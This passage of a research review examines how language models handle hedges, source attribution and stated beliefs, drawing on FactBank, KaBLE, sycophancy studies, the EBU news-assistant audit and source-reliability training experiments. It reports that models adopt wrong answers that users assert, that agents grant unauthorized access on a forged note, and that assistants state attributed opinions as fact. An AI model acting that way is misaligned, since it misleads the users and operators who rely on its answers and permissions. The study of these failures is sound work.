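| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 75.2 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 73.2 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4 | 66.0 | 14.4 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 17.1 | 18.2 |

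The best author score, 78.9 for OpenAI's o1, beat the previous record of 76.6, set by a fine-tuned system. The score understates how well o1 labels events, because a model can't get a triple right if DeBERTa missed the event. Dividing 78.9 by DeBERTa's 89.0 suggests, very roughly, that o1 gave the right label to nearly nine in ten of the events that DeBERTa found.

The nested scores look disastrous by comparison. With a best result of 25.3, it would be easy to conclude that language models can't tell how certain a company or an official is about a claim. Murzaku and Rambow's analysis of DeepSeek-R1's errors in the hybrid set-up doesn't support that reading. They sorted 326 nested errors as follows:

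- 123 source mismatches
- 150 event errors (77 missed events and 73 words that FactBank doesn't count as events)
- 53 wrong labels

The appendix to their paper swaps two of these figures, giving 73 wrong labels and 53 spurious events. Wrong labels therefore account for either 16% or 22% of the errors, so most of the errors are not misreadings of certainty.

The event errors are weak evidence about epistemic status. Many concern nouns like "construction", which FactBank counts as events only in some contexts. Some may also be DeBERTa's mistakes, since DeepSeek-R1 worked from DeBERTa's list.

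The source mismatches are more mixed. FactBank names each source by one word, so Trurit Inc. becomes "Inc.", and when the subject of "said" is "it", the source is "it". A model that correctly identifies the company "it" refers to is therefore marked wrong. Murzaku and Rambow used GPT-4o to convert the models' source names into FactBank's style, a step they call crucial in the published version. Without this conversion, DeepSeek-R1's nested score was only 17.5.

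But notation can't explain all of the mismatches. When GPT-4o had the correct source names to compare against, the score rose only to 27.1. Murzaku and Rambow report that the most common source error was naming the author instead of the nested source. In the Trurit sentence, this error would present the phasing out as the journalist's own assertion. Even if the label "certain" is correct, epistemic status is lost because an attributed claim becomes a bare assertion.

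Most of the wrong labels that Murzaku and Rambow describe involve future or uncommitted events. In "Mary offered to buy an apple", the buying should be unknown, but DeepSeek-R1 tended to label such events true or probable. The prompt may also have caused the opposite error, because it required models to label future events as unknown unless the text indicated a probability. Saurí's guidelines, however, treat the doubling in "AT&T said it would double its assets" as certain for AT&T. The prompt also put "might" and "likely" under the same label, so the study doesn't test whether models can distinguish possible from probable.

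Wrong labels made up 53 of the 326 errors, but this count may understate how often the model misjudges certainty. A label could count as an error only when the source and event were both right, and in many triples at least one was wrong. A cleaner test would give the model the event and the source and ask only for the label.

### Newer models

All seven models are now old, and nobody seems to have published FactBank scores for the leading models of 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from a different kind of test in *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), which measured how much one new sentence changes a model's estimate of how likely something is. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced each new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

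The test covered 15 combinations of model and settings, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. New sentences moved the estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15 cases, hearsay moved them about 2 to 9 points less than a stated fact did. The models therefore responded to the attribution, though mostly modestly. In seven of the cases, Jhang also found that hearsay made estimates more likely to move in the wrong direction, which a simple discount for an unreliable source wouldn't explain. The data specify only the direction each sentence should move an estimate, so they can't show whether the discount was too small.

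## How markers in a question change the answer

A model may label a hedge correctly and still mishandle it when answering a question. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues added each of fifty markers to the same trivia questions and measured how often OpenAI's models answered correctly. The markers contained no clue to the answers, yet GPT-3 got more questions right after expressions of doubt than after expressions of certainty.

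### Fifty ways to begin an answer

Each prompt consisted of a question and the first words of an answer, which the model completed. The table shows one question with several of these openings. The accuracy figures are for GPT-3 on 200 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset.

| "What is the capital of France?" followed by | Kind of opening | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Online says it's… | Weakener, evidential | 66% |
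| (no opening) | | 63% |
| Wikipedia confirms it's… | Strengthener, evidential, factive | 60% |
| Wikipedia says it's… | Weakener, evidential | 58% |
| I would need to double check but maybe it's… | Weakener | 56% |
| I'm certain it's… | Strengthener | 42% |

Zhou and colleagues classified 31 of the openings as weakeners, which lower the speaker's commitment to the answer, and 18 as strengtheners, which raise it. The remaining opening was a plain "It's". They also recorded whether each opening had a factive verb, an evidential, a source, a first-person pronoun or a "plausibility shield" such as "I think".

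Besides TriviaQA, they used Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset, clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and 53 questions about capital cities. Averaged over the four datasets, GPT-3 scored 47% with weakeners and 40% with strengtheners. The gap was 17 points on capital cities, so if the average weights the datasets equally, the gap on the other three averaged about 4 points. In one extreme case, opening with "We realize it's…" lowered accuracy on capitals to 14%, while many other openings left it at 100%.

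Factive verbs account for much of the gap. Eleven of the 18 strengtheners are factive, and these consistently led to lower accuracy than the rest. Evidentials improved accuracy on three of the four datasets.

These averages depend on debatable choices about which openings belong together. "Wikipedia says" counts as a weakener, although many people would take it as a reason for trust, and openings of this kind were among the best. "It must be" counts as both a strengthener and a factive, yet it scored 39% on *Jeopardy!*, higher than any other opening, though below the 45% GPT-3 scored with no opening. The results show that some groups of phrases did better than others, but not that sounding sure always lowers accuracy.

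The pattern held for most of the six models. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Model | Boosters | Hedges | Factive | Not factive | Evidential | Not evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 9.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7 | 27.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 33.6 | 34.7 | 30.1 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 39.2 | 46.8 | 34.7 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 43.3 |
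| text-davinci-003 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 55.5 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 77.1 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 79.9 |

Davinci, the main GPT-3 model in the study, had an error rate nearly 8 points higher with boosters than with hedges. For GPT-4 the gap was 3 points, but GPT-4 also made far fewer mistakes overall. Its error rate was 17.8% with hedges and 20.7% with boosters, a relative increase of 16%, compared with 14% for Davinci. In proportion to its errors, GPT-4 was therefore no less sensitive to the markers.

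Zhou and colleagues also tried openings with numbers. The opening "I'm 90% sure it's…" led to correct answers on TriviaQA only 57% of the time. Accuracy usually peaked when the number was between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%.

### Why certainty might hurt

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the strengthening phrases lower accuracy because they are rarer, since unusual wording in a prompt can make a model perform worse. Across the openings, accuracy on TriviaQA had almost no correlation (−0.03) with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a model.

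Weakeners didn't make GPT-3 more confident in its correct answers. On TriviaQA, it gave those answers an average probability of 53% after weakeners and 55% after strengtheners. But after weakeners, it spread probability more evenly among the alternatives to its top choice. Entropy, −Σ p log p, which is higher when the probabilities are more even, was 2.98 after weakeners and 2.92 after strengtheners. For capital cities, the figures were 3.08 and 2.88.

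These differences are small, but they fit the words' meanings, since someone in doubt gives more thought to the alternatives. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) later used a related effect to detect made-up answers. Adding an expression of uncertainty lowered the probability of wrong answers more than that of right ones, whereas expressions of certainty lowered both about equally. Neither result explains why GPT-3's top choice was right more often after a weakener.

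To look for an explanation, Zhou and colleagues counted how often five hedges and seven boosters appeared in the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. They used its section from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Hedges were about twice as common in answers as in questions, while boosters were more than twice as common in questions. They suggest that GPT-3 had learned these associations, and that "I'm certain" therefore made the text look less like it came from someone who knows the answer.

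In a sample read by hand, people asking questions often used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". People giving answers often used "I think" to correct somebody politely. "100%" was also a poor sign of certainty. Of 100 examples from the Pile, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

The counts for boosters, however, depend almost entirely on one phrase. The table gives occurrences per million words.

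| Expression | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| All seven boosters | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| The other six boosters | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| All five hedges | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| The other four hedges | 60.1 | 133.5 |

Without "I know", boosters are equally common in questions and answers. "I know" is not among the fifty openings; the closest is "We know it's…". People asking for help may often write "I know" to explain what they have already tried, rather than to express certainty about an answer. The finding about hedges is more robust because it holds without "I think". The Stack Exchange counts therefore give some reason to expect hedges to help, but little reason to expect "I'm certain" to hurt.

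A clear difference in the counts would still be only a correlation, because Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on text with the pattern removed or reversed. The Pile is also a stand-in for GPT-3's own training data, which OpenAI has not released. Grammar could also explain some of the results. GPT-3 got credit only if the right answer appeared within the next ten tokens, but a natural way to continue "We realize it's…" is with "a difficult question" rather than an answer. In a side experiment, Zhou and colleagues used about fifty examples to teach GPT-3 to add its own markers. Accuracy averaged 63% when the marker came before the answer and 80% when it came after, so words placed before an answer can lower accuracy regardless of their meaning.

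The experiment also can't show whether GPT-3 treats markers as evidence, because prompts such as "I'm certain it's…" leave the answer blank and so contain no claim for it to assess. A test of whether a model gives more weight to confident claims than to tentative ones has to include those claims in the prompt.

### When the prompt already contains an answer

Several studies from 2026 put epistemic markers in questions, mostly to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user appears to believe. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, most of them from TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested a right or wrong answer, using wording such as "I am very sure that the answer is X" or "I am not very sure that the answer is X". The unsure version persuaded the models least,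 whether the suggestion was right or wrong. A confident marker therefore helped accuracy when the suggestion was right, whereas confident markers hurt accuracy when GPT-3 completed unfinished answers.

Other wordings affected accuracy in ways that are hard to justify as a use of evidence. The most persuasive was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Quoting an unnamed expert cut it by 16 points. But users who claimed to be experts had almost the same effect as users who admitted to having no expertise. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the "we" wording may change the task, because the model may treat it as a request to continue a scenario in which it already holds that view.

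Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of stating falsehoods such as "London is the capital of France". They asked each model two yes-or-no questions, one about the false answer and one about the true one, and counted the model as persuaded only if it got both wrong. They analysed 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using only facts that each model already knew. Appeals to authority were among the most persuasive versions, wording with "definitely" did not stand out, and "The capital of France might be London" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive.

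The most persuasive versions also included statements in a tone meant for children ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") and commands to remember the falsehood. Neither gives a model a better reason to believe it. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was persuasive too, but a model that then answers "London" may be accepting the supposition, as a cooperative listener would.

Confident wording still tends to affect a model's answer when the question has no agreed answer. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) had users lean towards or against a given answer, with wording from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". Its score is essentially log₁₀(p₊/p₋), where p₊ is how often the model gives that answer when the user leans towards it and p₋ is how often it does so when the user leans against it. On moral dilemmas posted to Reddit, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, so it gave the answer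 roughly three times as often when the user leaned towards it as when the user leaned against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often.

The scores generally rose with the user's certainty, though not for every model and phrasing. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the user's view when the user sounded certain. A model that had only learned to defer to confident wording wouldn't do that.

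*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) provides the best evidence that recent models use information about sources. The study tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. Each model was given multiple-choice questions it had already answered correctly, with an added claim that a wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

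The effect of a stated accuracy rate is hard to explain by the tendency of certain phrases to occur near right answers. The models seem to use the rate as information about the claim, which they must have learned to do from some kind of training. Learning from usage and treating markers as evidence are therefore compatible explanations, since a model can learn from usage either what a marker means or only which words tend to follow it.

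Models also differ widely in how much weight they give a source. In a comparison that included both right and wrong suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions from users and 98% from sources described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 adopts far fewer unsupported claims, but it also fails to adopt most well-supported ones.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found less sensitivity to sources in a small test of five models acting as access-control agents. Each prompt contained a false note about an employee called Alice. When the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, the agents granted 81% of her requests, all of them unauthorized. "Alice is probably an admin" reduced this to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. Attributing the flat claim to a user made a clear difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5, which granted 47%. A forged "system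 of record" had no more effect than the bare claim, probably because the flat wording already seems to have had the maximum effect. Most of the models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion.

Models can still interpret hedges that they use badly. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick used the hedging words in a statement to estimate how likely the speaker thought it was to be true. It ranked phrases from "unlikely" to "almost certain" much as people do.

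### Hedged answers and model judges

Researchers and developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. A judge has to separate whether an answer is correct from how confidently the other model gave it. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee and colleagues added markers to answers without otherwise changing them, then gave five judge models a reference answer to compare against and asked whether the answers were correct.

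Weakeners lowered acceptance of correct answers the most. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no marker, 91.2% when they had a strengthener and 73.7% when they had a weakener. With weakeners, Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Human judges were about 87% accurate with or without markers, although each version of the test had only 100 answers and three judges.

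However, some of the weakeners may have made the answers worse. The list includes "I don't know", "seems unlikely" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which is odd in front of a definite answer. A judge that rejects "It seems unlikely that the answer is Paris" has arguably understood the sentence. The human judges were comparing each answer with the reference, so they may have ignored such phrases and checked only the name or date.

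Judges were also less likely to choose a hedged answer when comparing two. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 93.3% of the time when neither had a marker, 88.3% when only the correct one had a weakener, and 96.2% when only the wrong one did. In a separate comparison without known right answers, Llama 3 70B preferred answers from the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time. Adding weakeners to those answers cut this to 22.8%. A developer who used such verdicts as a training signal could teach a model to stop hedging. Lee and colleagues tried warning the judges about markers and asking them to reason before deciding, but both methods helped only partly.

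Judges built on newer models may do better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges that reasoned before judging were more robust to every bias it tested, including a preference for longer answers, but it did not test bias from epistemic markers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve kinds of bias and finds that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are highly susceptible to several.

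## Telling a stated belief from a fact

A language model can wrongly base its answer about what a user believes on whether the belief is true. This is the reverse of sycophancy, in which a user's belief changes the model's answer about the world. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Lyon is the capital of France. Do I believe that Lyon is the capital of France?" The correct answer is yes, because the user has just stated that belief, even though it is false. Many language models answer no to questions like this.

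### The KaBLE benchmark

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced this test as part of KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 multiple-choice questions. They started from 1,000 short statements in fields such as history, medicine and law. Half are true, and half are false versions that differ from a true statement in some detail. One false statement has the wrong pope calling the First Crusade, to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Each statement appears in 13 kinds of question, including these:

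| Question | Right answer if X is false |
|---|---|
| Is it true that X? | No |
| I know that X. Is it true that X? | No |
| I believe that X. Is it true that X? | No |
| I believe that X. Do I believe that X? | Yes |
| Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X? | Yes |

The third and fourth questions begin with the same sentence, so a model must distinguish the belief from the fact to answer both correctly.

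The 2024 study covered 15 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. On average, they confirmed that the user held a stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. The rate for false beliefs rose to 80.7% when the belief was somebody else's.

A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, extended the test to 24 models. Nature Asia's press release for the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives separate averages for older models and for "newer" ones, meaning GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models.

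| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy at verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when a first-person belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when a third-person belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at recognizing false statements and at reporting Mary's false beliefs, but only slightly better at reporting the user's false beliefs. Missing factual knowledge can't explain this gap, because a model that lacked the information about who called the First Crusade would have no basis for rejecting the user's belief about it.

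Suzgun and colleagues concluded that language models "cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact". They also found that most models lacked a robust understanding that people can only "know" things that are true. They worry most about uses where the belief itself matters. A psychiatrist, for example, may need an accurate record of a patient's false belief to make a diagnosis.

When a user stated a false belief, the models should have acknowledged that the user held it, but they corrected the user instead. Some news coverage got this main finding backwards. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reported that the models "failed to correct" false beliefs.

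### Eighteen ways to state a belief

KaBLE uses only the verb "believe" for the user's beliefs. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the fourth question in the first table with 18 expressions, most of them adapted from the marker templates of Zhou and colleagues (2023). They include "think", "suppose", "am certain", "was told", "read online", "seriously doubt" and "am N% confident", with six values of N from 0 to 100. Each question repeats the expression used in the statement, as in "I was told that X. Was I told that X?", and the right answer is always yes.

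Nguyen and Salim tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Their main measure, the gap, is accuracy when X is true minus accuracy when X is false. Averaged over the models, the gap was 28 percentage points for "believe". It was largest for "vaguely remember", at 50 points, and almost as large for "am certain", at 49. For "seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models were more accurate when X was false.

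Stated confidence affected accuracy only at the top of the scale. When it was between 0% and 80%, the five largest models answered at least 73% of the questions correctly, whether the claim was true or false. At 100%, their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims and barely changed on true ones.

Models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives percent accuracy for "believe". The last column shows the effect of adding an instruction not to fact-check.

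| Model | X true | X false | X false, no fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

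Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B have almost no problem with "believe", even without the instruction. The Qwen 3.5 models are the most recent of the ten, and three of them have the largest gaps, so newer models don't necessarily do better. The gap remained when Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the three options, so a habit of choosing a particular letter doesn't explain it.

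An earlier version of the paper, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, suggested that for some phrasings the weakness "may not exist". The later version is rightly more cautious, because only the negative expressions, such as "don't think" and "seriously doubt", removed or reversed the gap. The gap stayed large for the other kinds, including the evidentials.

### Checking the claim instead of answering the question

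Nguyen and Salim argue that the models show "task confusion", answering whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. When Gemma 3 12B was asked whether the user supposes that the wrong pope called the First Crusade, it wrote that the question "asks if the statement within it is true", pointed out the statement's errors about the pope and the Buddhists, and answered no.

To find out how common this was, the researchers had another language model classify the reasoning in 9,000 answers. It found fact-checking in about 43% of them. When X was false, the answers with fact-checking were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. The classification looks reliable, since it agreed well with the researchers' labels on 200 answers. But this is only a correlation, and something else in the prompt could have caused both the fact-checking and the wrong answers.

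The result for "seriously doubt" fits the diagnosis. If a model judges from the facts whether the user's doubt is justified, instead of reporting that doubt, it will answer yes when X is false and no when X is true. A general difficulty with false statements would not produce that reversal.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Nguyen and Salim added a sentence to the prompt stating that the model must check the facts, that checking was optional, or that its job was "not fact checking". The table gives average accuracy on false claims, in percent.

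| Expression | No added sentence | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

The ban on fact-checking helped in every row, and for "believe" it helped all ten models. The added sentence also reminded the model that the question was about "the user's stated belief", but this reminder seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. The other two versions of the sentence contained the same reminder, and the one that permitted fact-checking raised accuracy on the four belief expressions by only 8.5 points, compared with 32.4 points under the ban.

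Task confusion doesn't explain the whole gap. Even under the ban, the models were about 14 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones for the four belief expressions, compared with 38 without it. For "vaguely remember" the gap was still 27 points. Some models may have ignored the instruction, but the verb may also contribute. "Remember that" usually presupposes that the claim after it is true, so a person can't strictly remember that the wrong pope called the crusade, only seem to. A model that answers no to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" may therefore have understood the verb correctly and still been marked wrong, which makes the largest gap in the study one of the harder ones to interpret.

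The evidence on evidentials is also more limited than one would expect from the list of 18 expressions. Nguyen and Salim used only "vaguely remember" to represent the group in the instruction experiment, so they didn't test whether the ban also helps with "was told" or "read online". Those two would be more informative about provenance, because a person can have read something false online, and a model that denies they read it has failed to preserve the claim's source.

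### Suppressing attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked for the confusion inside the models by examining attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on some earlier tokens more than others as it computes each new one. Just before answering, all ten models put a larger share of their attention on the claim in questions they went on to get wrong than in those they got right. The difference was clear in nine of them, and longer claims did not explain it. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the share averaged 7.1% before wrong answers and 3.8% before right ones.

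This could mean that attention to the claim causes the error, or just that a model attends to a claim while checking it. To separate these possibilities, Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention by adding a negative number α to the raw scores between the answer's tokens and the claim's tokens. A model gives each earlier token a weight proportional to eˢ, where s is its raw score, so setting α to −2 reduces each claim token's weight relative to the other tokens to e⁻², or about 14%, of what it was.

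In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. The change could have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so Nguyen and Salim also tested it on "I believe that X. Is it true that X?", where the right answer for a false claim is no. Accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model could still check the claim when the question called for it.

The method did little for the other models. Eight of them changed by about one point or less on beliefs overall, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse at both tasks. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, the method helped much less than simply instructing the model not to fact-check, which raised its score on false beliefs to 92%. One reason may be that the method didn't change how the model processed the prompt. By the time the model starts its answer, its representations of the later words in the prompt can already contain information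 about the claim.

### Can models tell belief from fact?

Nguyen and Salim's results support KaBLE's central observation but weaken the conclusion that Suzgun and colleagues drew from it. Many models do deny that a user holds a false belief the user has stated, and the problem extends well beyond the word "believe". But a model that couldn't tell belief from fact would not improve so much after a one-sentence instruction. "Cannot reliably distinguish" is too strong a description of what these models can do, though it fairly describes how many of them behave by default. Suzgun and colleagues had noticed models correcting the user instead of answering, but had not tested how much of the failure this explained.

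The results for third-person beliefs also suggest that models can tell a belief from a fact. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give models a prompt stating that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. This task is easier than KaBLE in one respect, because the fact is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall it.

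It is less clear why the user's own beliefs are harder. The wording might suggest an error, since people who are sure of something usually just state it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that, in 41 open-weight models, verbs like "think" made the models more likely to attribute a mistaken belief to a character, and that human readers showed an effect of similar size. But doubt implied by the verb can't be the main cause in KaBLE, because "am certain" implies no doubt and its gap was much larger than that of "believe".

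Post-training is another possible cause. Du and colleagues measured how easily false statements persuade models before and after instruction tuning. Most models became harder to persuade, although Qwen3 8B became easier. A model that has learned to stick to the facts when a user gets them wrong will do better on factual questions, but it may also stick to the facts when asked what the user believes. Nobody has tested this explanation on KaBLE, and Nguyen and Salim used only instruction-tuned models.

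People also rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, so a listener might reasonably take "Do I believe that X?" as a request for a second opinion. In a conversation, a good reply to the user who believes Lyon is the capital of France would be "Yes, you've said so, but the capital is Paris." KaBLE's format requires a single choice between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable", so a model can't get credit for both confirming the belief and correcting it.

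Even so, one result is hard to excuse in this way. When the prompt required fact-checking before an answer about "the user's stated belief", accuracy on the four belief expressions fell to 37.2%, although the instruction did not conflict with the right answer. A model could find that X is false and still report that the user believes it, but many of these models reported the result of the check instead. This matters because users want assistants both to check facts and to report beliefs. Nguyen and Salim warn that a standing ban on fact-checking could also suppress corrections that users need.

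It is unknown whether the leading closed models of 2026 have the same weakness. KaBLE included closed models such as GPT-4o, but these are now old, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models. Their tests also covered only single questions, so they don't show whether a model keeps track of a user's belief over a long conversation.

### Opinion and fact in news answers

An assistant answering questions about the news has to keep track of what politicians, companies and experts think, much as FactBank's annotators did with nested sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested this in 2025 with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant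 had produced them.

The study's journalists also judged whether each answer made clear "what is someone's opinion and what is fact", including whether it attributed opinions to the right people. The table gives the share of answers with problems on this criterion, calculated from the study's published counts.

| Assistant | Significant issues | Some issues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 19.3% |
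| Copilot | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini | 6.1% | 18.1% |
| Perplexity | 6.5% | 17.8% |
| All four | 6.5% | 17.5% |

An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Significant confusion of opinion with fact was much less common than significant problems with sourcing (31% of answers) or accuracy (20%). But about a quarter of the answers had at least a minor problem with confusing opinion and fact.

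Typically, an assistant repeated an attributed claim without the attribution. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim from a Czech broadcaster's interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. When a Canadian broadcaster asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation without mentioning that several economists had disputed it.

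Models make nearly the opposite error in KaBLE, where they reject a stated belief because the claim is false. Here, the assistant accepts the claim but leaves out who made it. In both cases, the answer addresses the claim when it should address someone's attitude to it.

Other answers presented views as someone's opinion but named the wrong source. ChatGPT attributed the Ukrainian economy minister's views on a minerals deal to President Zelensky. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported on the criticism. Readers of Gemini's answer would still know the criticism was an opinion, but would be misled about who held it.

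The 6.5% is a rough estimate. The share of significant issues ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, and the EBU says some of the variation probably comes from how journalists applied the criteria. The journalists also worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were using, and they didn't rate any human-written answers for comparison. The results also come from older models, such as GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

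The figure also leaves out some errors of epistemic status that the EBU discusses under sourcing. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. In FactBank's terms, it turned "unknown" into "certainly not" and attributed the denial to a source that had taken no position.

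## Training on sources marked reliable or unreliable

A news assistant can look up who made a claim if the article is in its prompt. If the article was only in its training data, its answer depends on what its weights retained from training. A model trained on both an encyclopedia and an anonymous forum should rely more on the encyclopedia, but the training objective doesn't require this.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can learn to favor statements from a more reliable source. The researchers marked statements with random strings that stood for a reliable and an unreliable source. In later training, the model internalized new statements more when they carried the reliable source's string. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned something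 about how to learn, and did so through ordinary training rather than an algorithm designed for the purpose.

### The two stages

Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with aliases such as "xyz", so that the model couldn't answer questions about them from its earlier training. They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. A typical training example is "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen".

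Each definition identified the person behind an alias. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means roughly "xyz is Cleopatra, according to qwerty". Here "qwerty" is the tag, which stands for the source. The tags were random strings with no meaning from pretraining, so the model could learn about them only from the experiment.

| Stage | Tag on the definitions | People | Questions in the training data |
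|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reliable | 1,000 | Answers fit the definition |
| One | Unreliable | 1,000 | Answers contradict the definition |
| Two | Reliable | 320 | None |
| Two | Unreliable | 320 | None |
| Two | New | 320 | None |

In stage one, if a definition tagged reliable identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. If a definition tagged unreliable identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc were all false of Socrates, for instance that abc lived in the United Kingdom. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model could benefit from a definition only by connecting it to the related questions through its weights.

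Stage two introduced new aliases with definitions but no questions, so nothing in that stage showed whether a definition was accurate. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it was true of the person named in the definition, regardless of the definition's tag. The score therefore measures how far the model treated each definition as true. The other 1,040 people were controls, including 400 whose aliases appeared in questions but had no definition.

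Krasheninnikov and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B, which had already been pretrained on the Pile. They ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people into groups.

### What the model learned from each tag

In stage one, the model answered held-out questions better when an alias had a reliable definition than when it had none, and slightly worse when the definition was unreliable. The model had thus absorbed some of the false definitions, even though five answers in the training data contradicted each one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that it simply associated an alias with the name beside it.

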